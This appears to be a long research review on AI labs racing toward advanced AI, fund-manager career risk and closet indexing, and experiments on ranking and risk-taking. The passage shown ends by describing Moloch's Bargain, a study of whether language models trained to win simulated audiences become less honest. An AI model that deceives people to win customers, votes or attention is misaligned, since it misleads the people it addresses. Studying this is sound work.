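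$$U_n = e^{-\bar{H}}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where *H̄* is the danger accumulated over the whole period, averaged across the labs. The second discounts profits at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month until the lab's arrival date *T*. *Π* is the prize, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the lab is worth even if it loses. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

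Labs go too fast for two reasons. Speed improves a lab's chance of taking the prize from its rivals, though the industry as a whole gains nothing from this because some lab will win anyway. Each lab also ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others' profits, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Let *V* be the fall in accumulated danger from one more month of delay. In the racing equilibrium,

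$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at a half, the right side is about 8.3% a month. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. The table shows what happens if one or both of the reasons for going too fast disappear.

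| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share that is best for the three labs together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

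Removing the contest for the prize cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. But if the labs first start counting all the danger from their own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds much more strongly to any reward for speed.

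Gan also reports that if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains less than half of the difference on average.

| | 75% chance when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Reduction due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

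### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took, along with the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. Because the contest has to account for whatever speed the other causes cannot explain, the calculation shows how much the prize would have to matter if labs raced this fast, but it cannot show that they do.

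Gan bases the 25% case on forecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff as fast as Gan's, so they aren't directly comparable. But if the chance is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't choose the 50% share, however strong the contest is.

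The 69-month figure is an extreme result of the model, since reaching it would require labs to stop nearly all capability research. They would still arrive eventually because Gan assumes their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Other important simplifications are that labs cannot change speed in response to a rival, earnings from customers during the race don't count, and the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The common rule maximises the labs' combined profits, ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits the public might get from having advanced AI sooner.

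In theory, publishing research could replace the common rule. If every lab immediately shared all its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry. Labs would then choose the same slow pace that the rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### One lab's restraint and the White House accord

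Gan finds that a lab can do little by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three obeyed the rule. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last in this model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

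Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

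In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would use part of the added safety to race harder and would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With a 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

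The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how Gan models the accord. The model has no product launches, so an audit cannot delay one. If auditors in practice made companies wait before training or releasing a model, the accord could slow development even if its terms did not cover speed. Gan also doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work.

### When labs might hold back on their own

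In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for labs to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms are safe while neither has gone beyond the level that safety research has reached, but if either does, a disaster could end both firms' profits. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety research once both firms have reached it.

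Firms' behaviour depends on the effective hazard *λ*, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, *α* how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
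| *λ* between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

In one of the paper's examples (*g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1), the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. On the paper's scale, two firms that are level each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both would prefer pacing. But whether they race or pace can depend entirely on what each expects from the other. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless has little reason to slow down. If it has a small lead, it gets 0.345 by racing from the start and 0.340 by pacing until its rival catches up and then racing again.

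This differs from Gan's result that voluntary restraint collapses. Gan's labs choose a speed once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to race if the other does. The threat works only if they notice the other racing in time. If models stay secret until release, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. At middling levels of danger, pacing therefore survives only if this delay is short enough. When the danger is low, firms won't pace even if they can see everything their rivals do.

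Information has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams decide once and cannot respond to each other. Knowing that a rival is close behind may give a team another reason to take fewer safety precautions. Leaderboards could have either effect, since they show how close rivals are but include only the models that labs choose to submit.

Unlike Gan's model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe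 would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. With few firms, it can also make the result safer because they can put more into safety, but with many firms it makes the result more dangerous. If a firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, labs respond less reliably. With the baseline numbers, rivals don't respond to a very small cut by one lab, and if the prize were smaller, they would respond by speeding up.

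A large lead may also allow a developer to be safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win the race and still achieve a high level of safety. A crowded leaderboard could therefore be a warning sign if it means no lab has a large lead, though a lab's lead depends more on its unreleased models than on its public rank.

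### Implications for the three claims

In Chen and colleagues' game, labs have a clear reason to chase benchmark scores. The game predicts that training for a benchmark will be common where models have similar scores and moving up one place brings many more customers or much more money, and rare where a lab has a secure lead or rewards decline gradually with rank. If labs trained for benchmarks just as heavily when nothing depended on their rank, something other than competition for rank would have to explain it.

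In Raman and colleagues' model, shared tests make similar labs build similar products, but labs with different strengths can stay different. Shared staff and methods may also make labs alike. To separate their effect from that of rank, researchers would need to see whether labs change their investments when a leaderboard changes how it weights its tests. None of these models includes a manager who copies others for fear of being wrong alone, so they cannot show whether benchmark hugging, in the sense used in finance, happens at AI labs.

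The race models show how competition could make AI more dangerous, but in them labs compete to develop advanced AI first. The same argument would apply to leaderboards only if a high rank helped a lab do that, for example by attracting investment to buy more chips.

Chasing benchmark scores could reduce the risk of catastrophe in some cases. A lab that uses computing power to train for a benchmark has less left for research that would bring advanced AI closer. In Gan's model, moving computing power out of capability research delays the arrival of advanced AI and lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the lab took that computing power from safety research instead, the risk would rise.

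## What records of fund managers show about career risk and closet indexing

Fund databases list who manages each fund, what it returned and often what it held, so researchers can see how far a manager strayed from the index and whether that manager still had the job a year later. The records give fairly good evidence that career risk makes managers invest more conventionally, though much of it comes from the 1990s. Researchers still disagree about whether clients lose money when managers stay close to the index to protect their jobs.

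### Measuring how far a fund strays

Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto introduced active share in a 2009 paper, *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* The formula compares the fraction *w* of the money in each stock *i*:

$$\text{Active share} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|w_{\text{fund},i} - w_{\text{index},i}\right|$$

Suppose an index has 50% in stock A, 30% in B and 20% in C, while a fund has 60%, 25% and 15%. The differences of 10, 5 and 5 points add up to 20, and half of that gives the fund a score of 10%. The formula halves the sum because the extra money in A comes out of B and C, so the sum counts the same bet twice. An exact copy of the index scores 0%, and a fund that holds none of the index's stocks scores 100%.

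The fund in this example amounts to an index fund with 90% of the money and a bet on A against B and C with the other 10%. Fees make this a poor deal for the client. *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes* (Danieli, Harris and Pichini, 2020), a working paper for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reports average yearly costs in 2018 of 1.42% for active European funds and about 0.3% for index funds. The client pays the extra 1.12% on all the money, but only a tenth of it is invested differently from the index. A would have to beat the average of B and C by about 11 points a year for the client to do better than in an index fund. With an active share of 80%, the stocks the manager favoured would have to beat the ones they replaced by only 1.4 points.

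Active share counts every deviation equally, whatever its effect on returns. A manager who replaces each bank in the index with a different bank, and does the same in every other industry, will have a high active share, but the fund's returns may still follow the index fairly closely. A manager who moves a fifth of the money from banks into oil companies will have a lower active share and probably a higher tracking error, so researchers often use both measures. Neither can prove that a fund is a closet indexer, because some genuine strategies produce portfolios that resemble the index, and closet indexing also depends on what the fund told its clients.

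Estimates of how common closet indexing is therefore vary. Powell (2026), in *High active share funds are now the worst performers*, reports that ESMA screened more than 2,600 European share funds in 2016 and concluded that between 5% and 15% of them could be closet indexers.

Danieli and colleagues later studied 3,206 European funds, with €1.41 trillion between them, from 2010 to 2018. They flagged a fund as a potential closet indexer in any year when its tracking error was below 3 points, movements in the index explained more than 95% of the variation in its returns, and it rose or fell by 0.95% to 1.05% for every 1% move in the index. The share of funds flagged peaked at almost 11% in 2018. The flagged funds' active share was about 13 to 18 points lower than that of other funds, which suggests that the conditions identify funds whose holdings resemble the index.

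The flagged funds were usually larger and older than the rest. Danieli and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about trade may have led more managers to play safe in 2018, and Petajisto found in 2013 that closet indexing in the US had grown in volatile and falling markets since 2007. Nervous managers might well behave this way, but the three European conditions depend on returns, so more funds could also meet them in a year when most shares rose and fell together, even if no manager changed a portfolio.

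### Do managers stay close to protect their jobs?

To show that career risk matters, researchers need to find that managers with more to fear behave differently from managers with less. Chevalier and Ellison (1999) did this in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* by comparing younger managers with older ones, because in Holmström's theory of reputation, one bad year does more damage early in a career.

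They followed 453 people who each had sole charge of a US growth fund, or a growth and income fund, at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Each year they checked whether the manager had kept the job. They counted a departure as a "termination" if the manager then disappeared from the fund database or turned up managing less money. By this definition, 15.5% of managers lost their jobs in an average year. Some may have left by choice, but few were retiring, since only 4 of the 98 who disappeared were over 60. Those who disappeared had also done worse, on average, than those who moved to another fund.

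Poor results raised the risk of termination far more for younger managers. Trailing the average manager by 10 points raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 for a manager ten years younger.

The penalty for bad results was also much larger than the reward for good ones. Among managers under 45, each point below the market (after adjusting for risk) raised the chance of termination by 1.72 percentage points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.32. If a young manager takes an even gamble on finishing 5 points ahead or 5 points behind, losing adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance of termination and winning removes 1.6, so on average the gamble adds 3.5. A manager who cared only about keeping the job would turn it down. For managers aged 45 and over, Chevalier and Ellison found no significant difference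 between the two effects, and both were fairly small.

Employers also seem to have punished unusual choices directly. Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund differed from the average for its type in its mix of industries and in its unsystematic risk, the part of its ups and downs that the market doesn't explain. The table shows the change in the chance of termination, in percentage points, for a manager one standard deviation more unusual than average, separate from any effect of the returns themselves.

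| Manager | Unusual industries, fund trails market | Unusual industries, fund beats market | Unusual risk, fund trails market | Unusual risk, fund beats market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Age 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only three of these figures are statistically significant: both of those for a 35-year-old who trails the market, and the 2.7 for a 45-year-old with unusual industries. Young managers therefore fairly clearly suffered more for failing in an unusual way than in a normal one, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory of herding predicts. It is much less clear that employers punished them for unusual choices that worked.

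This happened even to a star, Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund. In 1995 Magellan beat 80% of growth funds, but the press criticised Vinik for putting so much of the fund into technology stocks. In 1996 he moved money into cash and bonds, trailed the market by 6 percentage points and left. Chevalier and Ellison cite *The New York Times*' view that the way he had fallen behind hurt him more than the shortfall itself.

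Younger managers behaved more cautiously. In data for 1992 to 1995, a manager ten years younger than average took about 7% less unsystematic risk and held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the average for the fund's type. Chevalier and Ellison cite similar findings in other professions. Lamont found that economic forecasters move further from the consensus as they age, and Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that younger stock analysts stay closer to the consensus and tend to publish after their older colleagues.

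Age is an imperfect stand-in for career risk. Older managers are those who survived, perhaps because they were good at making unusual bets. Some may also have become hard to remove. A fund company might give its conventional funds to younger staff, in which case the managers didn't choose to be cautious. The differences in behaviour are modest, and age explains only a small part of the variation between funds. Still, younger managers, who faced the larger penalty, were more conventional on every measure, so career risk probably had something to do with it.

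A company might fire a manager it considers merely unlucky in order to keep clients' money. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that when a fund has done badly, replacing the manager roughly halves the resulting outflow, though the estimate is imprecise. Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2020), in *Performance Isn't Everything*, conclude that managers' careers depend largely on returns and flows of clients' money, although women are less likely to be promoted than men with similar records.

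Career risk can make managers cautious, but fees can tempt those who are behind at mid-year to gamble, because clients move money into the year's best funds and a fund's fees rise with the money it manages. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that those behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the second half by more than those ahead. Busse (2001) found no such pattern in daily returns, so the result may come partly from using monthly returns to measure risk. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that managers who were behind at mid-year took less risk than those who were ahead when dismissal was a serious threat, and more when it wasn't. This fits the theory that people copy others when they fear finishing last and gamble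 when only the top places are rewarded.

### Does staying close cost investors money?

A manager who hugs the index out of fear might do clients no harm if the manager's own ideas would have been worse. Whether hugging harms clients depends on how the more active funds perform.

Cremers and Petajisto (2009) found that in US data from 1990 to 2003, the funds with the highest active share beat their indexes even after expenses, and those that had done well tended to keep doing well. Funds with the lowest active share trailed. Petajisto reported similar results in 2013 with data up to 2009. Investors and regulators quickly began using active share, and some funds began to advertise it.

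Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski of the investment firm AQR reexamined the same funds in *Deactivating Active Share* (2016) and argued that the difference came from the indexes. Funds with high active share mostly invest in small companies, and funds with low active share mostly in large ones. Small-company indexes did worse in those years, so they were easier to beat.

Suppose a small-company fund and a large-company fund both return 8%, while the small-company index returns 7% and the large-company index 9%. The first fund beats its index by a point and the second trails by a point, so the first manager looks 2 points better, even though both funds' clients earned the same return. The first manager arguably deserves credit for doing well in a poor market. Comparing funds that follow the same index avoids the problem. When Frazzini and colleagues made that comparison, the more active funds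 were still slightly ahead, but by too little to rule out chance. Within individual indexes, higher active share was as likely to go with worse returns as with better ones.

Cremers disputed this reading, but his later figures showed little of the original advantage. According to Morningstar's *How passive investing is driving the decline of active fund alpha*, an article by an outside contributor, Cremers updated the results in 2016 to cover 1990 to 2015. The most active funds had an unexplained gain of 0.71% a year, which was not statistically significant. The gains had come before 2002, and Cremers's figures for 2002 to 2015 show that even the most active fifth of funds fell short. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cremers had helped invent the measure and AQR sells investments of its own.

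### The reversal after 2010

More recent data suggest that staying close to the index became the better choice. Hannah Unterberg of the University of California, Irvine, studied US share funds from 1984 to 2024 in *Passive Flows, Active Woes* (2026). The Western Finance Association's *2026 Program* (2026) lists it as the winner of a best-paper award in investment management. Unterberg used a four-factor measure, which compares each fund's return with the return from the same exposure to the market, company size, cheap versus expensive shares, and shares that had recently risen. The figures below are percentage points a year, as Powell and Morningstar report them.

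| Measure | Up to 2009 | 2010–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average active fund, after fees | −0.72 | −1.82 |
| All active funds weighted by size, before fees | −0.01 | −0.66 |
| Most active fifth minus least active fifth, before fees | +0.85 | −1.11 |

(The last row starts in 1990, and the other two in 1984. A column by Aaron Brown in Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives the shortfall for all active funds since 2010 as 0.81 points instead of 0.66.)

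The early advantage of 0.85 points was not statistically significant, which supports Frazzini and colleagues' doubts about it. The later deficit of 1.11 points was only weakly significant. After fees, the gap between the most and least active funds grows to 1.51 points, and the evidence is somewhat stronger. Unterberg also compared funds that follow the same index in the same month, and the deficit remained, so the objection to the 2009 paper doesn't explain this result.

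Unterberg thinks active managers did poorly after 2010 because clients moved their money. Since 2010, index funds have grown from 19% of the money in US share funds to more than half. Another possible explanation is that a few giant technology companies drove the market and active managers owned too little of them, but Unterberg told Brown that this couldn't account for the poor results of active small-company funds.

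The three-stock example shows why this would hurt unusual funds most. When a client moves $100 out of the active fund, the manager sells $60 of A, $25 of B and $15 of C. The index fund that receives the money buys $50, $30 and $20. The net effect is $10 of selling in A and $5 of buying in each of B and C. The net selling is 10% of the money moved, which equals the fund's active share. If the active share were 80%, moving the same $100 would cause $80 of net selling in the stocks the manager had overweighted.

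These trades seem to move prices. When flows alone would have increased a fund's holdings by one percentage point in a quarter, its return was 1.8 to 2.7 points higher. After Unterberg accounted for this effect, the link between high active share and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

A test based on paydays gives better evidence of cause and effect. Many Americans' retirement contributions go into index funds in the first few trading days of each month, regardless of how funds have performed recently. When those flows were unusually large, the least active funds earned 0.026 percentage points more per day on those days than during the rest of the month, and the most active earned 0.021 points less. Flows into and out of active funds produced no similar pattern. About half of the effect of index-fund flows is still present after three years.

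By the same measure, flows favoured the most active funds before 2010, so some of their apparent skill in that period may have come from new money arriving, and some of their apparent failure afterwards from money leaving. The flows also gave managers a reason to hug the index unrelated to fear of dismissal, because funds that resembled the index did better.

### European funds and the comparison that matters

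Danieli and colleagues found the opposite in Europe for much of the same period. From 2010 to 2018, potential closet indexers underperformed other active funds by 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points a year, after costs and after adjusting for how strongly each fund moved with its index. Funds with higher tracking error or higher active share tended to perform better.

Several problems make this finding less certain. Unlike Unterberg, Danieli and colleagues did not adjust for company size, so the active funds' lead could reflect a different mix of stocks. When they compared each fund with itself in other years and controlled for its other characteristics, the combined flag and active share no longer had a significant link with performance. Active share measured against the index named in the fund's prospectus also lost its significance once they added those controls. The paper also gives an average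 risk-adjusted return of 9.7% a year, which is far too high for a return that excludes the market's gains. The measure probably still includes some of the general rise in share prices.

Potential closet indexers charged annual fees only 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points lower than other active funds, while the average index fund charged 1.12 points less. Their clients therefore got about 5% to 7% of the discount an index fund would have given them, for a similar portfolio.

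Whether hugging harms clients depends on what else they would have bought. A closet indexer is almost certain to be a worse deal over time than a cheap index fund, because it delivers similar returns at a much higher price. It may be better or worse than a truly active fund. In Unterberg's data for 2010 to 2024, the least active fifth of funds fell short by 0.90% a year after fees, while the most active fell short by 2.41%, so a client who wanted an active fund and unknowingly got a closet indexer may well have saved money. Most active funds still do worse than cheap index funds. According to Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report*, only 38% of active funds survived 2025 and beat the average index-tracking fund of the same type.

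### What carries over to AI labs

The fund records make it more plausible that AI labs imitate one another out of fear, but nobody can repeat Chevalier and Ellison's test on labs. Their data covered hundreds of managers doing nearly the same job, about 200 terminations and a public record of each fund's investments. Few labs compete near the top of the leaderboards, their leaders change too seldom for reliable statistics, and their most important research plans are secret. A published capability profile, which shows what a model can do, is more like a fund's return than its holdings. Funds can earn similar returns from different stocks, and labs can reach similar profiles through very different research, as in Raman and colleagues' model.

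Chevalier and Ellison's managers also faced two pressures that are easy to confuse. Losing to the market carried a heavy penalty for young managers, so they had a reason to hold something close to the market. They were also penalized for unusual choices, which gave them a reason to resemble other managers, whose average portfolio might differ considerably from the market. For a lab, the nearest equivalents are the pressure to keep up on a benchmark and the pressure to choose the same methods as rivals.

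A fund manager can copy the index cheaply and keep matching it. A lab has to train its own model or distil one, which means training it on a stronger model's answers, and the original may have a successor by the time the copy is ready. Imitation is therefore a less attractive way for a lab to avoid embarrassment than closet indexing is for a fund. A worried lab might first train its model to score well on a particular test, which costs less than matching a rival's whole model. Distillation makes copying cheaper and so more attractive, mainly for labs that are already behind and would be content to stay close.

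If most customers and investors want only the best model, labs have more to gain from first place than fund managers do. That should lead to bolder research and less imitation, at least among labs that can survive a failure. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that job security matters as much as the size of the prize. By the same logic, a lab that has fallen behind should take more risks if it has years of funding, but stick to methods that investors already recognise if it must raise money within months. A lab could switch between the two as its finances changed.

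Clients can leave a fund whenever they like, and most see little except its results. A lab's board and largest investors can ask to see unreleased models and hear why a project failed. If they use that access, a leader has less to fear from one disappointing launch and less reason to imitate other labs. If they rely on public rankings instead, the pressure could be worse than in a fund, because a few large funders can withdraw far more money at once than any ordinary client. Boards and investors may also replace a leader after a bad result to reassure other investors, as fund companies seem to do. Founders who control their companies are harder to dismiss, so they should behave more like the older managers in Chevalier and Ellison's data and feel freer to differ from their rivals.

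Unterberg's results are weak evidence about whether unusual labs will do worse than conventional ones. Active funds suffered because moving money between funds meant selling one set of shares and buying another. A customer switching from one AI model to another has no comparable effect on the quality of the first lab's research. The warning about timing does carry over, since the link between being different and doing well reversed within about twenty years in an industry with far better data than AI has.

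When a fund does badly, the loss falls on clients who chose to invest and can take their money out. An AI accident could harm people who never used the product and have no way to punish the lab. A lab therefore has less reason than a fund to avoid imposing losses on others, unless the law or its own board gives it more.

The difference also changes what it means to play safe. A fund manager who stays near the index protects their job and, apart from fees, exposes clients to little risk beyond that of the market. A lab executive who stays close to rivals may have to release models as fast as they do and spend no more time on safety tests. If the whole group is moving too quickly, the choice that best protects the executive's career could be dangerous for everyone else. Evidence that fund managers take fewer risks when they fear for their jobs is therefore no reason to expect similar fears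 to make labs safer.

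## Experiments with people and AI models under competition

Younger fund managers may have been cautious because they feared for their jobs, or because their companies gave them the cautious funds. Experiments can separate such explanations. If researchers decide at random who sees a ranking, the people who see it differ from the rest only by chance, so a clear difference in behaviour probably comes from the ranking. No experiment has done this with real AI labs. The people in these studies played for small sums and for at most an hour and a half, and the AI models were small and trained to please simulated audiences.

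### Taking risks when behind

Even a rank that affects neither pay nor reputation can change how much risk people take. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) showed this in an experiment with 252 finance professionals who regularly made investment decisions. According to the 2016 draft, which covers 204 professionals, each player spent eight rounds dividing money between a safe asset that returned 1.5% a round and a risky one that returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Players could borrow to put up to twice their money into the risky asset.

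They played in groups of six. Some groups saw no ranking, and others saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth after each round. In a third set of groups, pay also depended on the final table, with the top three sharing all the money and the bottom three getting nothing.

| Arrangement | Average share of money in the risky asset | Change for each place further down the group |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 88% | −2.8 points (not significant) |
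| Ranking that doesn't affect pay | 104% | +5.7 points |
| Ranking that decides pay | 111% | +7.8 points |

Players in first place put about 95% of their money into the risky asset, whether or not they saw a ranking that didn't affect their pay. Bottom-half players who saw the ranking put in 116% to 120%, about 30 percentage points more than those who didn't. The extra investment raised their expected return by about 0.6 percentage points a round and the standard deviation by about 4.8. Any further effect of tying pay to rank was too small to distinguish from chance.

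The same experiment with 432 students gave a different result. According to Kirchler and colleagues, students who were behind took more risk only when rank decided their pay. Finance may attract people who care about rank, or it may teach people to care about it. AI researchers could resemble people in finance or the students.

Nobody in this experiment could lose a job, so the gambling fits what Kempf and colleagues found among fund managers who had little reason to fear dismissal. The experiment provides little evidence about imitation, because players saw how much money the others had but not how they had invested it. A contest that punishes last place may work differently from one that rewards first. Dutcher and colleagues (2015) found that people were more motivated to avoid last place than to compete for the top, and that their effort varied less when they were avoiding last place.

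The effect of rank on risk-taking also depends on what the ranking measures. *Skill, effort, luck* (Krull, Pelster and Steinorth, 2022) found that people in third place took 17 percentage points more risk than people in first when the ranking reflected skill or effort, but only 11 points more when it reflected luck. People usually see an AI leaderboard as a measure of skill, which could make a low rank harder to accept.

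In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 players. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it.

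A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 90%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of one.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The maximum risk may have mattered so little because a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds, against a rival who always plays Safe, turns a tie into a win and doubles the prize. The chance of a setback from that choice is only 10% even at the highest setting.

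Looking for other patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise an even chance to about 65%.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were slightly higher with a larger lead. The researchers also caution that these are only associations, because the whole history of the race shapes each choice.

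Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI accident would hurt others too.

### Buying points and neglecting unranked work

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) gave 585 French students a direct way to try to raise a score. The students worked in groups of three, turning numbers into letters for ten two-minute rounds. They earned €1 a round however much they did, and they could read magazines instead.

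Students who saw their rank averaged 28.8 correct answers a round, about 25% more than the 23.2 averaged by students who saw no ranking, even though a higher rank earned them nothing. They did no work in 0.6% of rounds, compared with 7.8% for students who saw no ranking.

In some of the groups that saw a ranking, people could also spend their wages to change it, paying five cents for each point they added to their own scores or took off other people's.

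| What students could buy | Bought points in an average round | Bought points at least once | Average correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 28.8 |
| Points for themselves | 15% | 35% | 28.1 |
| Deductions from others | 7% | 35% | 25.5 |

In rounds when students bought points for themselves, they spent an average of 28% of their wage. They bought more when they were in second or third place or tied with someone, and those who paid for deductions mostly targeted the person just above them. In another version, the winner's screen showed a gold medal and the loser's a donkey hat. In that version, the share of students who paid for deductions in an average round doubled to 14%, while the share who bought points for themselves stayed the same.

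Letting students inflate their own scores hardly reduced their real work, and those who worked hardest also bought the most points. People can therefore both chase a score and do the job well. But the points cost these students only money and took no time, while training for a benchmark takes up staff and computing power. Letting students sabotage others did reduce real work, and it cancelled more than half of the gain from showing the ranking.

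Charness and colleagues call these purchases unethical, though the rules allowed them. All the students who could buy points also saw their ranking, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have bought points without seeing it. Students bought most when they were behind or tied, which suggests that they did it for the rank.

In another experiment, people divided their effort between work that counted towards a rank and work that didn't, a choice similar to the one a lab faces between benchmarks and safety. In *Monetary and Social Incentives in Multi-Tasking* (Stefan, Huber and colleagues, 2020), 286 finance professionals worked on puzzles from an intelligence test. Before each puzzle, they chose whether a correct answer would earn money for themselves or €10 for measles vaccines. In half of the rounds, they learned afterwards how they ranked among 13 people, counting only the puzzles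 they had solved to earn money for themselves.

On average, the ranking did not significantly change how people divided their effort between paid puzzles and charity, but it affected those ahead and those behind differently. Even without a ranking, people who did badly in the first round moved towards paid puzzles in the second. The researchers measured the percentage change in the share of correct answers that earned a player money, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. Without a ranking, this change was 16 points higher for people who had done badly than for people who had done well. With a ranking, it was 31 points higher. An estimated 8 of the extra 15 points came from those ahead giving more effort to charity and 6 from those behind giving less, with the remaining point due to rounding. The 15-point difference was only just statistically significant.

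If labs behaved like this, competition for rank could reduce safety work at the labs that were behind without changing the industry's total. An industry average would not show this reduction, and one careless lab may be enough to cause an accident.

Personal values predicted people's choices much better than the ranking did. About 40% of players solved puzzles only for themselves and about 30% only for charity, with or without a ranking. Raising the pay from €5 to €15 a puzzle made no significant difference. The people a lab hires may therefore affect its safety work more than its place on a leaderboard does, though Stefan and colleagues did not assign people's values at random.

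### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win customers, votes or attention also makes them less honest. They used two small open-weights models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

For sales, the model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches, with instructions to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom commented on both pitches and picked one. El and Zou trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They used 1,024 products for training and 1,024 new ones for testing. They did the same with political candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and with news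 articles and simulated social media users.

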